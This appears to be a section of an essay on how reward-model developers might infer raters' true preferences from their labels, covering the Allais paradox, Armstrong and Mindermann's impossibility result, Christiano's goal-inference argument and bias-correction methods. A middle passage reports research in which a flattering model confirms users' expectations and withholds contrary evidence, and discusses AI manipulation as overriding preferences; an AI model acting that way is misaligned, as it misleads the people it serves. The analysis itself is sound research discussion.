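Instead of having a developer decide what counts as a bias, raters could decide for themselves. By this standard, a label is good if the rater would still stand by it after thinking it over. The statistician Leonard Savage offers a well-known example, which Infante and colleagues discuss. Savage considered two choices between gambles:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
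- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000

When Leonard Savage first considered Maurice Allais's pair of choices between gambles, he preferred a certain $500,000 in one and a 10% chance of $2.5 million in the other. Together, these preferences contradicted his own theory of rational choice. He then redescribed the gambles as lotteries with 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, so only the other 11 matter, and those 11 offer the same prizes in both choices. After seeing this, he switched to the 11% chance of $500,000 in the second choice and regarded his earlier answer as a mistake.

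Savage freely endorsed the result. But he was testing his answers against his own theory, which showed only that his two answers conflicted, not which one to change. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1974 study of the same puzzle in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds and contradicted what they had said was rational. The paper also cites evidence that the order of questions can change people's judgments of their own values.

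A rater who reflects with a chatbot's help could face a stronger influence. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user who repeatedly tries several options and learns from the results. The user registers every success, but the more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. Biechy and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the user's starting beliefs, the user has some chance of staying with an inferior option forever and growing ever more certain of it. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the user already reasons correctly from distorted experience. Biechy and colleagues argue that a flattering model makes this worse by confirming the user's expectations and withholding evidence against them.

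Armstrong and Mindermann propose defining manipulation as overriding a person's preferences, which an AI system does when it puts the person in a situation where their behavior serves those preferences badly. This definition captures what is wrong with a manipulative advertisement, but applying it requires already knowing the person's preferences. It also has no neutral baseline, so a system that merely fails to make someone more rational counts as overriding their preferences.

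A developer could have raters reflect several times, with different advisors (people or models) arguing for each response, and keep only the labels that stay the same every time. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's rule to reflection, so it would leave some pairs unranked as well. It also wouldn't detect an influence that all the advisors share.

### The same choices fit opposite preferences

A developer who has chosen a standard still has to work out what a rater's labels show about that rater's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which scores the available actions, and a planner, which includes the person's biases and turns those scores into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior.

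Take a rater who always picks the encouraging response A over the more informative response B. All of these explanations fit:

| Reward for A | Reward for B | How the rater chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | A |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the lower reward | A |
| 0 | 0 | Picks A whatever the rewards | A |
| 0 | 1 | Adds 2 points for warmth, then picks the higher total | A |

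A standard reward model assumes that raters tend to pick the response with the higher reward. Someone who thinks the warm tone misled the rater instead assumes the explanation with the 2-point bonus. The rater's choice is not evidence for one assumption over the other.

Modeling choices as random doesn't show that raters prefer what they pick. If a rater picks A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts A's score 1.1 above B's. If the developer reversed the sign in the formula, so that it assumed people tend to pick what they like less, A's score would be 1.1 below B's and the model would fit the data equally well. The usual sign assumes that people tend to pick what they like more, which hardly anyone would dispute.

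*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward that always fits a person's choices perfectly, the logarithm of how often they take each action. For a single choice between two responses, the difference between these logarithms is exactly the Bradley-Terry score gap. But in a sequence of actions, this reward also includes the value of what each action leads to, so it can wrongly predict what the person would do if circumstances changed.

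Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behavior. Watching the person in more situations doesn't solve this, because some planner will fit the new behavior too. Without further assumptions, a system can't even limit the harm it might do, because whatever it does, some possible reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

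### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Such a program also produces the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone.

Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In another, whatever the person does gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. Both need only a few lines on top of a description of the behavior. Reversing both the rewards and the planner's response to them also adds almost nothing, so a sensible explanation is about as simple as one in which the person wants the exact opposite.

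A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation is a single character.

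Looking at how a person reaches a decision can sometimes help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds strong cards in a poker game against Bob and calls (matches his bet). She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer who could see the steps that led her to call could tell these two cases apart, but only by knowing what each step represents in her mind.

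### Why better prediction isn't enough

Christiano, who also led the early work on learning from human comparisons, raised the problem in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants, and he considered it wide open.

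A perfect model of a person's behavior only lets a system imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the system also needs a model of which parts of the behavior are mistakes. Christiano therefore wrote that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." More accurate prediction doesn't supply that model, so a reward model that predicts every label correctly still reproduces the labelers' mistakes.

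Christiano accepted that simple assumptions about error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Whether shared assumptions are enough

In practice, people always use assumptions to interpret choices. They constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They find this hopeful because a few such assumptions and enough data might suffice to infer what people want.

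In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note that people can recognize someone's goal even when they fail to reach it. Their program does this too, by assuming that people plan a little way ahead, act, and plan again.

The assumptions have to be right, however. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that a wrong model of behavior almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and that in some settings a tiny error in the model can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward function. Very weak assumptions let an observer infer little. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well. Assuming only that the person's average loss from poor choices approaches zero over time lets an observer infer their favorite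 action in each situation, but not how they rank the rest. The observer can infer much more by assuming that the person is more likely to choose better options according to a fixed formula, but real people don't follow such a formula exactly.

Schwarzer and colleagues suggest collecting behavior on tasks where the goal is known, then training a model to infer goals directly from behavior. Their method came close to the best possible score on a standard test with flawed behavior. A developer could similarly have raters compare medical answers that a pharmacist has already checked, measure how much a confident tone sways them, and use that to correct their other labels. This works only if raters make the same errors on the checked and unchecked answers. That is plausible if both answer questions about dosage, but less so if the unchecked ones are about whether to quit a job, where no one knows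 the correct answer.

A careless correction for bias can also underweight good labels. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticizes methods that give less weight to every answer on a question likely to trigger a bias, because they also reduce the weight of answers from raters who avoided it.

Experiments can test some assumptions, and Biechy and colleagues show why observation alone may not be enough. Suppose an app's tips work half the time, and a user recognizes every success but mistakes 40% of the failures for successes. The user will count 70% of the tips as successes (the 50% that work plus 40% of the 50% that fail) and behave exactly like an unbiased user whose tips work 70% of the time. No one could tell the two users apart from a record of their choices.

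An observer who can intervene may do better. If an app deliberately gave a run of bad tips, an unbiased user would lose faith in it, while a user too confident in the app to notice its failures would keep using it. Biechy and colleagues proved that such a test can identify this kind of bias with few errors if the user starts out confident enough. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on confidence. It also requires giving people bad advice on purpose, which is easier to justify with paid raters than with someone using the app to plan a business.

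The impossibility result rules out learning preferences from choices alone, but it doesn't make every correction for error arbitrary. Still, where people disagree, as they do about how much comfort is worth, a developer's model of error would add a contested value judgment to the labels.

### What each standard counts as a good label

The standards lead to different judgments of two labels from the examples. In one, the rater preferred the hotel response that falsely promises step-free access, and in the other, the rater preferred the encouraging bakery response, A, to B.

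| Standard | When a label is good | False promise about the hotel | Encouraging bakery response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed preference | The rater would give it knowing the relevant facts | Bad | Good if knowing the costs wouldn't change the choice, though nobody can fully inform the rater about both lives |
| Choices that survive every format | The rater never gives the opposite label in any format that counts | Good if the rater always picks it, unless the developer discards uninformed choices | Not good, and neither is the opposite label |
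| Stable inner preference | It matches what the rater would choose without bias or error | Bad | Depends on whether warmth counts as a bias |
| Endorsement on reflection | The rater stands by it after thinking it over | Good until someone tells the rater the truth | Good if it holds up whoever guides the reflection |

A developer cannot reach any of these verdicts from the label alone, and would have to check the facts, repeat the comparison in other formats, justify a model of error, or consult the rater again.
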